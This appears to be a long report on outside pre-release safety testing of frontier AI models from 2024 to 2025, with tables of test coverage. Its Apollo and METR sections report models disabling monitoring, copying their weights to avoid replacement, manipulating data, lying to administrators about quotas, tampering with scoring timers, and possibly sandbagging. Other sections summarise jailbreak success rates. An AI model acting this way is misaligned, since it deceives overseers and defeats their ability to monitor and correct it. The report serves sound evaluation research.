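OpenAI tested the more catastrophic risks itself, under its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 attempts at replicating itself, though it completed some of the steps. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, helped write the biology questions, but OpenAI ran the test. Only persuasion rose above "low" risk, and only marginally. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional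 human writing overall, but were more persuasive in three cases out of twelve.

### METR and Apollo Research test GPT-4o after its release

The card also contains the first assessments by named evaluation organisations in an OpenAI card since GPT-4's. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research after releasing the text model, to add what it called "an additional layer of validation".

METR built a simple agent on GPT-4o and gave it multi-step tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. The tasks were meant to test abilities a model would need before it could copy itself or speed up AI research. The card gives a total of 86 tasks in 31 families, while METR gives 77 tasks in 30 families, as did an earlier version of the card. METR compared the model with people given different amounts of time for the same tasks. It found no significant increase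 over GPT-4 in these abilities.

Apollo Research used 14 tasks to test whether GPT-4o had abilities that scheming would require, but did not test whether it was inclined to scheme. The model did well on questions about what characters in simple stories believed, and moderately well on questions about what it was and how it could affect the world. It was much weaker at acting on such knowledge, and managed only the easy level in all three kinds of task that required this. In the first kind, it had to notice that it could succeed only by modifying itself or a future copy, and then do so. In the second, it had to exploit or create false beliefs in someone else. The third was a single task in which Apollo gave it 33 scenarios where its aims differed from its developers', to see whether it would work out that it should obey them only while they were watching.

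Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". The gap between the model's results on question-answering and on agent tasks is decent evidence for that, but Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's best performance, which could partly explain the weak scores. Readers of Stein-Perlman's *GPT-4o system card* (2024), a forum post on the card, discussed whether fine-tuning would have helped, partly by making deliberate underperformance less likely. The reader who raised the point later conceded that it applies to dangerous-capability tests in general and not especially to scheming.

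Neither assessment could have affected the decision to release the text model. In the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the assessments as "better than nothing" but thought testing before deployment would have been much better.

### Were companies really using outside evaluators?

Stein-Perlman, who also scored AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, had made a broader complaint in May 2024. Many people concerned with AI safety believed that METR regularly got to test models before release. He argued that this was wrong: METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Other evaluators did not appear to have much either. He went through the main companies one at a time:

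| Company | Outside evaluation before release | What its policy offered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, by unnamed groups that apparently included UK AISI, with shallow access | To explore how to involve independent third parties |
| Anthropic | None since Claude 2 | External audits, as an early idea for a higher safety level |
| OpenAI | None since GPT-4 | Independent audits of its risk scorecards, with no mention of outside evaluations before release |

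Stein-Perlman's first version missed the outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he added after a reader corrected him. Meta and Microsoft had reported outside red teaming or plans for it, but he did not accept red teaming as a substitute for evaluation. He described red teaming as a few people with relevant expertise each spending about ten hours trying to get something dangerous out of a model. In an evaluation, specialists run a partly automated set of tests that they may have spent 10,000 hours developing.

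He also wanted evaluators to have deeper access than users would get. If an evaluator cannot produce dangerous behaviour with the filters off, the refusal training removed and ideally the ability to fine-tune the model, users of the normal product probably cannot either. Failure with every protection in place is much weaker evidence of safety, since attackers may have more time or better jailbreaks than the evaluator. Someone who steals the model's weights can also remove the protections, so testing for that risk requires the tester to be able to remove them too. He suggested that a company should either switch off each protection for the test or argue explicitly that attackers will not get past it.

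The evidence supports the claim about METR. The dated list in METR's *Evaluation reports* has no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. A list of published reports could omit confidential work, but METR had by then said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that even the 2023 tests were not audits, and nothing in the Claude 3 or GPT-4o card suggests an undisclosed programme of outside evaluation before release.

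The contrast between ten hours and 10,000 is less convincing, because it compares one person's time with a model to a whole team's time building a test. At ten hours each, the people who red teamed GPT-4o would have spent more than 1,000 hours in total. Some of the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro worked full time and built automatic tests, which puts them between his two categories. A commenter on *GPT-4o system card* who red teams models for biosecurity also questioned fixed tests. He wrote that the most dangerous answers always came in open-ended conversations where he used everything he knew, and that a multiple-choice test would not reveal the most a model could do.

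Organised tests make it easier to compare models. METR could report that GPT-4o was not significantly more capable than GPT-4, which would be very hard to establish from two sets of conversations by different red teamers.

Red teaming also covered harms that METR's and Apollo's organised outside evaluations did not, including those involving accents, impersonation and emotional attachment to a voice. This does not refute Stein-Perlman's argument, which he limited to dangerous capabilities, but anyone who took "outside evaluators" to mean all outside testing would have underrated what OpenAI did before it released the voice mode. The best level of access also depends on the harm. Google had a sensible reason to leave the filters on when testing for bias, since biased output matters to the people who use the finished product. For weapons and hacking, where the danger is a determined attacker,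 Stein-Perlman's case for removing the filters seems much stronger.

Stein-Perlman acknowledged that sharing an unreleased model could leak a company's product plans, capabilities or embarrassing examples of misbehaviour. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Fees were not the difficulty, since METR takes no payment. Companies have supplied it with access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

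A person who had apparently worked on the evaluators' side of the Anthropic project replied with a more ordinary explanation. He said Anthropic had been rebuilding the systems that ran its models, which made it hard to keep the test model online, and both organisations kept changing their contact people. He thought that once the arrangements existed, sharing a model should be about as easy as clicking a button. He suggested that companies could publicly adopt a rule of thumb that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it.

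Another commenter had put the question to someone at one of the companies, who said outside evaluators were very slow and the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. This answer is second-hand, but the simple agents that METR and Apollo used on GPT-4o give it some support. It is a reason for companies to give evaluators tools and time. Outside evaluators are still needed, because a developer has an interest in the result however well it tests its own model.

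### Coverage marks for the period

For Gemini 1.0, the table counts the red-teaming exercise that included outside experts under safeguards. It counts Google's own studies of deception, and of whether the models would notice and exploit chances to modify their surroundings, under scheming. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the table records only outside work, and a dash means Google did not list the domain among the areas for its outside groups.

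Claude 3 gets the more cautious label, "Developer", for CBRN and cyber because the consultants and advisors may have been Anthropic's own staff. The outside policy testers count towards both safeguards and societal harms, as Llama 2's red teamers did. Anthropic's tests using prompts about election misinformation count towards persuasion.

GPT-4o is marked "Developer" for CBRN because outsiders helped write that test but did not run it. It is also marked "Developer" for cyber because METR used its cybersecurity tasks to measure autonomy. The GPT-4o red teamers' work on misinformation counts towards persuasion.

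| Domain | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (February) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February) | Claude 3 (March) | GPT-4o (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Unnamed | Unnamed | Developer | Developer |
| Cyber | Unnamed | Unnamed | Developer | Developer |
| Autonomy | Unnamed | – | Developer | After |
| Scheming | Developer | – | Not reported | After |
| Safeguards | Unnamed | – | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Persuasion | Developer | – | Developer | Unnamed |
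| Societal and user harms | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed |

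## June 2024 to February 2025: Government institutes test biology, cyber and software skills

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024. A few weeks earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman had complained that no outside organisation had evaluated a Claude model before release since Claude 2. Anthropic announced that it had given the new model to UK AISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, to test before release. UK AISI passed its results to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a body within the standards agency NIST that later became CAISI. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called sharing the model a rare move. Until then UK AISI had apparently received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

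Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that UK AISI tested a "near-final model" and that METR made an initial exploration of abilities relevant to autonomy. It does not list the domains UK AISI covered or give any results from outside testers. In its own tests of CBRN, cyber and autonomy, Anthropic used internal research techniques to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The addendum does not mention outside testers having access to these techniques.

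Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full round of tests only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that point, but Anthropic tested it anyway, to improve its testing methods and because it had promised the White House, the G7 and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to test major models before release.

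In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with US AISI. Anthropic's Jack Clark had told Politico that testing before deployment was hard to implement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes him welcoming the government institutes and third-party testing.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes then jointly tested two models. One was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could also operate a computer, which Anthropic released under the same name on October 22. The other was o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI released on December 5. The institutes published a 50-page technical report on Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a similar one on o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both developers received the initial findings before releasing their models.

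The institutes tested both models on biology, on cyber, and on software and AI development, which this report counts as autonomy. They tested safeguards only for Sonnet. The o1 report gives no reason for this, but the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for release, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the released model.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a plain-language summary, lists four techniques:

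- question answering, usually with another model grading the answers and a person checking them
- agent tasks, in which the model works through a problem with software tools
- probing by a scientific expert who watches the model work
- red teaming to find jailbreaks (for Sonnet only)

For the agent tasks, the institutes ran the model in a loop, much as ARC had done with GPT-4, until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first ran it on a separate set of practice tasks, read the results and fixed problems with the prompts or tools.

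The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same report.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
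|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores show the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. On the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means matching the best human result. The o1 report's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but its results section gives 36%, as does US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

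Many of the differences are too small to mean much. UK AISI tested Sonnet on only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% is a difference of one challenge. o1 made the clearest gain, on the US challenges, where it solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them did.

The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, which gives a rough check on how steady the scores are. Its UK apprentice-level score rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, while its US machine-learning score fell from 57% to 49%. Its success rate at building a fake Anthropic service that steals access keys rose from 20% to 60%. The institutes had changed some tasks and time limits between the reports, and the second report used the public version of the model. o1's 48% on machine learning is therefore not comparable with Sonnet's earlier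 57%.

### What the joint tests found in each domain

In biology, US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research skills. The questions cover DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it had software for analysing them. The software greatly improved its results on sequences, so a test without it would have understated what a real user could do.

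o1's results were similar, although it still scored below the experts on sequence questions. It matched them on cloning questions when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. US AISI also made some sequence questions open-ended, and most models did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice options had been helping them. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

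US AISI tested ordinary research skills rather than knowledge of weapons, and was still unsure how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risk. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings for either model. The public evidence therefore covers only a small part of CBRN and includes no capability results on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Both institutes tested cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. US AISI took 40 challenges from public competitions. UK AISI used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. UK AISI's experts rated difficulty by skill level, including "technical non-expert", who might be a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "apprentice", who has one to three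 years of professional experience.

UK AISI also investigated some of Sonnet's failures by giving it hints. In one challenge, Sonnet found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with more guidance. In another, it could not write a working attack even after UK AISI gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code. These failures are better evidence of a limit in Sonnet's abilities than a low automated score, because more information did not fix them.

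The o1 scores are harder to interpret. The institutes tested an early version that often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output, and they only partly worked around this. These problems may explain part of the gap on a UK task with deliberately faulty tools, where o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. o1 also kept solving more of the US challenges as its step limit rose, after the other models had begun to level off. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available.

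The software tests ranged from fixing bugs to removing duplicates from a large dataset, which takes a human expert about six hours. METR had devised more than half of UK AISI's task types. One task in the o1 round resembled the older idea of autonomy. The model had to keep a program writing to a file after the model itself had been shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with 21% for the upgraded Sonnet.

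The safeguard tests had the most worrying results. UK AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet with an unchanged attack it had developed against the June version. The new model complied with 78% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. The attack barely affected its accuracy on hard science questions, so attackers would not have had to use a less capable model. A simple template also raised Sonnet's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%.

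US AISI used public jailbreaks to get Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Both institutes considered this weakness normal for models at the time. They tested only the protections built into the model, not other measures a developer can take, such as monitoring accounts and banning users.

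US AISI and UK AISI did not judge whether the models were safe to release. They called their findings preliminary and warned that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the models and get past the safeguards. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet names the two institutes and METR as outside testers but omits their results and the domains they covered. It does not mention that Sonnet's safeguards had failed against known attacks.

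### Scheming, autonomy and jailbreaks in the o1 card

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) gives much more space to outside findings. Apollo Research had tested GPT-4o for the abilities that scheming would require. It tested o1 for these too, and also tested whether o1 would scheme when it had a reason to.

Apollo gave o1 a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it at all costs, and put it in situations where deception was the most effective way to succeed. The model then came across information that created a conflict, such as a memo about its replacement. The card reports how often o1 acted covertly in three of these situations:

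| Situation | What o1 did | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| It believed that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal | Tried to switch off the monitoring | 5% |
| It found memos about plans to replace it with another model | Tried to copy what it took to be its own weights over the new model | 2% |
| Its assigned goal conflicted with the user's | Manipulated data to favour its own goal | 19% |

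o1 seldom confessed. Apollo's own paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), reports that it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. Apollo also found scheming in models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the ability was not peculiar to o1.

These rates show that o1 could work out a deceptive plan by itself and sometimes carried it out, which was new compared with the GPT-4o assessment. They do not estimate how often o1 would deceive a normal user, because Apollo had built the situations to make scheming attractive, and the instruction to pursue a goal at all costs is not typical of ordinary use. Scheming was much rarer without that instruction. Apollo thought a catastrophe unlikely because o1 was not capable enough as an agent, though it had not designed the tests to measure that directly.

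METR tested an early version of o1 on autonomy. The agents it built with this version did no better than the best public model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did well on some difficult machine-learning tasks but badly on others that looked simple. The two institutes also tested an early version, which had faulty tool use, so all the outside evidence on o1's autonomy may understate the released model's abilities.

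OpenAI tested o1 against jailbreaks in an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where members of the public compete to jailbreak models. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. For malicious code, the rates were 5% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed o1's higher rate on text to its longer and more detailed answers, which graders more often judged unsafe once a jailbreak had worked.

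Other outside red teamers compared anonymous answers from o1 and GPT-4o side by side on subjects they chose, including hacking, attack planning, scams, biology, hateful speech and self-harm. They rated o1 as safer in about 60% of conversations and GPT-4o in 28%. This is compatible with the arena result, since the red teamers were comparing whole answers and arena players were trying to defeat refusals.

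### GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: fewer red teamers, more use of internal results

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Its system card (OpenAI, 2025) again names Apollo and METR. Apollo ran similar scheming tests and found that GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 but higher than GPT-4o, so it considered the risk lower than o1's. The card's main text gives no rates.

METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint, saved before training finished. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 30 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR also saw some of OpenAI's internal results, with explanations, and found that its own quick experiments roughly agreed with them. The work combined a small independent evaluation with a methodology review, and METR thought checking developers' results this way was promising. But it warned that tests of a fully trained model can support only limited assurances.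 Stronger assurances might require testing during training and checking whether the model underperforms on purpose.

GPT-4.5 had less outside red teaming than o1. OpenAI introduces the system card's safety tests by promising results from an "external red teaming campaign". However, it reused attacks that red teamers had developed against earlier models, because it judged them still hard enough to be useful. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of one set of these attacks, which covered illicit advice, extremism, political persuasion and self-harm, and on 46% of another, which covered risky advice such as attack planning.

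Reusing attacks makes models easier to compare, but it can favour the newer model. OpenAI had built the first set against its o3-mini model, which avoided unsafe answers only 26% of the time. GPT-4.5 may have scored higher partly because nobody had tailored the attacks to it. Red teamers working directly with GPT-4.5 might have found weaknesses that no earlier model had.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before GPT-4.5. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that US AISI and UK AISI tested the model before release in CBRN, cyber and autonomy, the domains of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The card gives no separate results from the institutes, and they did not publish a joint report as they had for earlier models.

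Anthropic also ran trials with internal and external participants to test whether the model helped people do better on weapons-related tasks. These participants do not count as outside testers because Anthropic designed the trials. It also used third-party expert red teamers and consulted outside experts on its final results, and that consultation is closer to a methodology review than to testing.

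Anthropic tested six versions of the model during training, two of them helpful-only. It did not repeat the human trials on the final version but checked that its automated scores fell within the range of earlier versions' scores. Anthropic concluded that AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections were still enough, but it found that the model had given trial participants some help and thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3.

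### Llama 3.1 and Amazon Nova: studies by the developer and by contractors

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper on the release, describes two experiments on whether the model helped attackers. In the cyber study, 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experts, tried hacking challenges first with the internet alone and then with Llama as well. In the weapons study, small teams planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks with or without the model. Meta found no significant benefit from using the model in either study.

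Outside specialists helped Meta design the weapons study, but Meta ran it, so it counts as the developer's own. Meta also says that unnamed external subject-matter experts took part in its red teaming, helping to sort the risks into categories and look for weaknesses in critical areas.

According to NIST, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 that tested Llama 3.1 on three ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics and questions in 14 languages. None of the benchmarks covered any of the seven risk domains. The institutes wanted to practise testing a model together, and knew the mathematics test was probably too easy to distinguish between models.

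In its December 2024 technical report on the Nova models, Amazon names contractors that tested for particular risks. ActiveFence, a content-safety company, red teamed for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, while the consultancy Deloitte tested biological risks. Amazon describes their work only briefly and does not publish their findings.

### Why outside testing moved towards national security

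The government institutes tested biology and cyber risks under their own names and with published methods. Unnamed experts had done most of this testing before. Red teamers or the developer still tested for everyday harms such as bias and misinformation.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute concentrated on risks with the greatest potential for harm, on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and on work that others were not already doing. A government body can use secret information about weapons and hostile groups that a university or private red-teaming firm would not have. Anthropic's policy had a similar focus and required tests for catastrophic risks in CBRN, cyber and autonomy.

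Tight deadlines may also have influenced the choice of tests. UK AISI expected its quickest automated tests to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while extensive work with experts or human participants could take several weeks. Hacking challenges and multiple-choice questions fit a short period of access before release, but it would be much harder to find out in a week whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

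In their safeguard tests, the institutes used requests that Sonnet would normally refuse, including some about suicide, self-harm and fraud, and measured whether an attacker could get it to comply. They did not try to decide what Sonnet should refuse because, they said, what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and differs between companies and between Britain and the United States.

UK AISI listed societal impacts as one of its four priorities, including whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. Neither joint report includes such tests, but UK AISI may have run some privately, as it did in biology, or left them until after release.

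For the upgraded Sonnet, Anthropic's own red team covered 14 policy areas in six languages, including elections, child safety, hate and violent extremism. It found slightly less harmful output than from the June version, though requests framed as fiction or role play still caused problems. Unnamed third parties helped red team the model's new computer-use ability for violations of Anthropic's usage policy. This division of labour was reasonable, but it left outsiders with much more published evidence on hacking than on the problems an ordinary user was likely to meet.

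### Coverage marks for the period

The marks for the upgraded Sonnet and o1 are based on the institutes' reports as well as the developers' cards. For the June version of Sonnet, CBRN and cyber are marked "Developer" as a caution because Anthropic did not disclose what UK AISI tested. Its safeguards mark is based on Anthropic's announcement that external experts had tested the model's safety mechanisms.

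Gray Swan's work on o1 counts under safeguards, and the side-by-side comparisons count under societal harms. OpenAI ran o1's persuasion tests itself. The attacks OpenAI reused on GPT-4.5 count as its own tests because no outside red teamer examined that model. For Llama 3.1 and Nova, a dash means the developer credits no outsider with work in the domain, even if it ran its own tests.

| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Llama 3.1 (July) | Upgraded Sonnet (October) | o1 (December) | Nova (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | GPT-4.5 (February) |
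|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Developer | Developer | Named | Named | Named | Named | Developer |
| Cyber | Developer | Developer | Named | Named | – | Named | Developer |
| Autonomy | Named | – | Named | Named | – | Named | Named |
| Scheming | Not reported | – | Not reported | Named | – | Developer | Named |
| Safeguards | Unnamed | Unnamed | Named | Named | Named | Developer | Developer |
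| Persuasion | Not reported | – | Developer | Developer | Named | Not reported | Developer |
| Societal and user harms | Developer | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed | Named | Developer | Developer |

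## March to July 2025: Late, missing and detailed reports of outside tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement promoted the model's abilities but did not mention safety. On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said that Google had apparently broken promises made to the US government and at international summits, including its 2023 White House commitment to publish reports on significant new models.

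### Gemini 2.5 Pro: three months to a full report

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, 22 days after the model's release. In the six-page card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card's information on safety tests "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The technical report appeared in late June, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), and Google posted it to a public archive of research papers in July.

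Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. The company labelled the early versions previews and tied the full report to the finished product. But the public could already use the previews, so people could seek help with cyberattacks from them regardless of the label.

The dispute revived in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), accused the company of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, that its models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and other third parties, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google had not named UK AISI in its technical report. In its statement, Google DeepMind still did not say which version the institute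 had tested, when, or for what.

### What Google's unnamed testers did

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the full technical report, describes outside tests in four domains: autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN and societal risk. Google chose a small set of civil society and commercial groups for their expertise and paid them for their time, but did not name them. They tested Preview 05-06, a version from May, so their work cannot have informed the decision to release the model in March. They did not test the final version. Google reserves this programme for its most capable models and had not used it on the smaller Flash models.

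The groups had only black-box access, for several weeks, through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. They could turn the safety filters down or off as far as AI Studio allows. The Future of Life Institute puts the longest access at three to five weeks, which is fairly long for outside testing, and adds that testers could send more queries than ordinary customers.

| Google's domain | What the outside groups did | What Google reports they found |
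|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | Gave the model goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage | About as capable of scheming as other models; not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though it might reward hack |
| Cyber | Built simulated company networks with realistic flaws and obstacles; also tried prompt injection | A marked increase in ability over Gemini 1.5 Pro; no result for prompt injection |
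| CBRN: chemical and biological | Had experts play attackers who used the model to plan a mission, then graded the plan for scientific and logistical feasibility | Detailed and often accurate answers in some scenarios, but steps too broad to enable an attacker |
| CBRN: radiological and nuclear | Asked single questions across the whole chain of risk, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics | Accurate answers without enough technical detail to act on |
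| Societal risk | Tested whether the model recognised and complied with harmful requests about democracy and radicalisation | No result given |

As with Gemini 1.0, the groups worked independently. Each then gave Google its report, its prompts and the model's responses. Google DeepMind's specialists reviewed this material, rated how severe the outputs were, and noted whether any crossed the company's "Critical Capability Levels", its thresholds for dangerous abilities. The public gets only Google's summary, so readers cannot tell whether any group disagreed with Google's ratings.

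The cyber finding is the most credible of the five because it agrees with Google's own tests, which produced a result that was inconvenient for the company. In those tests, the model crossed an early-warning threshold for helping attackers but stayed below the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on protections.

The societal tests may have been the most useful to Google, which had no internal tests of the same harms and passed the findings to the teams responsible. They are also the only tests in the table for which Google published no results.

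Google's label "autonomous systems" is misleading, because the outside group studied whether the model would covertly pursue the wrong goals, which this report calls scheming. Google ran its own tests of autonomy, using five of the seven challenges in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR devised. It dropped the other two because they required internet access. Gemini's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of what the best human-written solutions scored. Google still judged the model to be below its alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because the tasks were short and self-contained. That reason may be sound, but an outside reviewer could usefully have checked it.

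### Llama 4 and Grok 4: little to read

Meta and xAI disclosed less than Google. Meta released Llama 4 in April, again with downloadable weights. According to the Future of Life Institute, its model card mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a CBRN attack, but doesn't give their method or scope. For cyber risks, Meta says it worked out how attackers might use the model and built challenges based on those uses. The institute found no mention of automated AI research, scheming or outside testing before release.

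This was a step back from Llama 3.1, for which Meta had described two experiments and credited outside experts with part of the red teaming. Outsiders can test an open model once it is released, with deeper access than they get to most closed models. But Meta cannot withdraw the weights if those testers find something bad.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. Its model card is dated August 20, several weeks later. It reports scores on public tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge, a set of hacking challenges, and tests of deception and persuasion. xAI used other organisations' questions, including SecureBio's virology test, but ran them itself. The Future of Life Institute found no test of automated AI research.

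xAI gave the institute two different answers about outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from July, records xAI choosing the answer that it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Later in the year, xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, though it did not name the testers. It said they had:

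- access to a helpful-only or base model (one without safety training), for more than five weeks in the longest case
- higher limits on queries than ordinary customers
- permission to publish, after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work

xAI added that the tests had finished before it deployed the model widely inside the company, and that it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests.

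The two answers could both be true, because the July responses do not specify an xAI model and may concern an earlier one. If the later answer is accurate, xAI's testers had longer access than Google's or OpenAI's. However, xAI has not identified the testing organisations, the risk domains they covered or their findings, so the claim cannot count towards any domain in the table below.

### o3 and o4-mini: five named organisations

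On April 16, the date on Google's six-page card, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a detailed system card. In it, OpenAI (2025) names five outside organisations and summarises the findings of three.

| Tester | Domain | Time with the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | Cyber and biology | Not given | Not published in the card |
| UK AISI | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards | Not given | Not published in the card |
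| METR | Autonomy | 15 days | Time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Not given | Less scheming than o1, but some deception in realistic tasks |
| Pattern Labs, a security company | Cyber | Not given | Limited help to a moderately skilled attacker |

METR found that both models could complete longer tasks than any public model and had beaten its projection from earlier trends. It also caught o3 reward hacking in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by altering the timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) later gave a rate of 0.7% across one set of tasks. METR had scored successful hacks as zero, so they did not inflate its time horizon estimate.

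A model that reward hacks to get a high score might also sandbag, or deliberately hide its abilities, when a low score suits it better. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that it might not be detectable from outputs. It said reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. It also repeated the warning from its GPT-4.5 evaluation that tests of a fully trained model can support only limited assurances. METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk.

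As it had done with o1, Apollo gave the models a goal and nudged them strongly to follow it. In one test, the model had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised, in return for administrator rights, not to use a certain tool, and then used it anyway. Apollo thought scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but expected smaller harms without proper monitoring, such as a model covering up a mistake and leaving a user with faulty code. It also found that o3 could sabotage another AI model when told to, which is a measure of ability and not inclination.

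Pattern Labs set 36 hacking challenges. Each model solved 23 of them, but none of the four hard ones. o3 sometimes mistook a minor setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. OpenAI's own tests had similar results. Neither model could get through the simulated networks unless OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

Separately, outside red teamers compared how the models answered prompts that included images, without knowing which model gave each answer. They tended to judge o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all the reasoning models safer than GPT-4o.

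OpenAI controlled much of what readers could learn from this work. It told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results fell under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the final say on what went into the system card. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 classify the outputs of unreleased models, and anything a tester discovers by using them, as confidential. OpenAI linked to METR's full report from the card, so readers could compare METR's account with the company's, but they could not do this for the two government institutes.

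### Were the testing windows too short?

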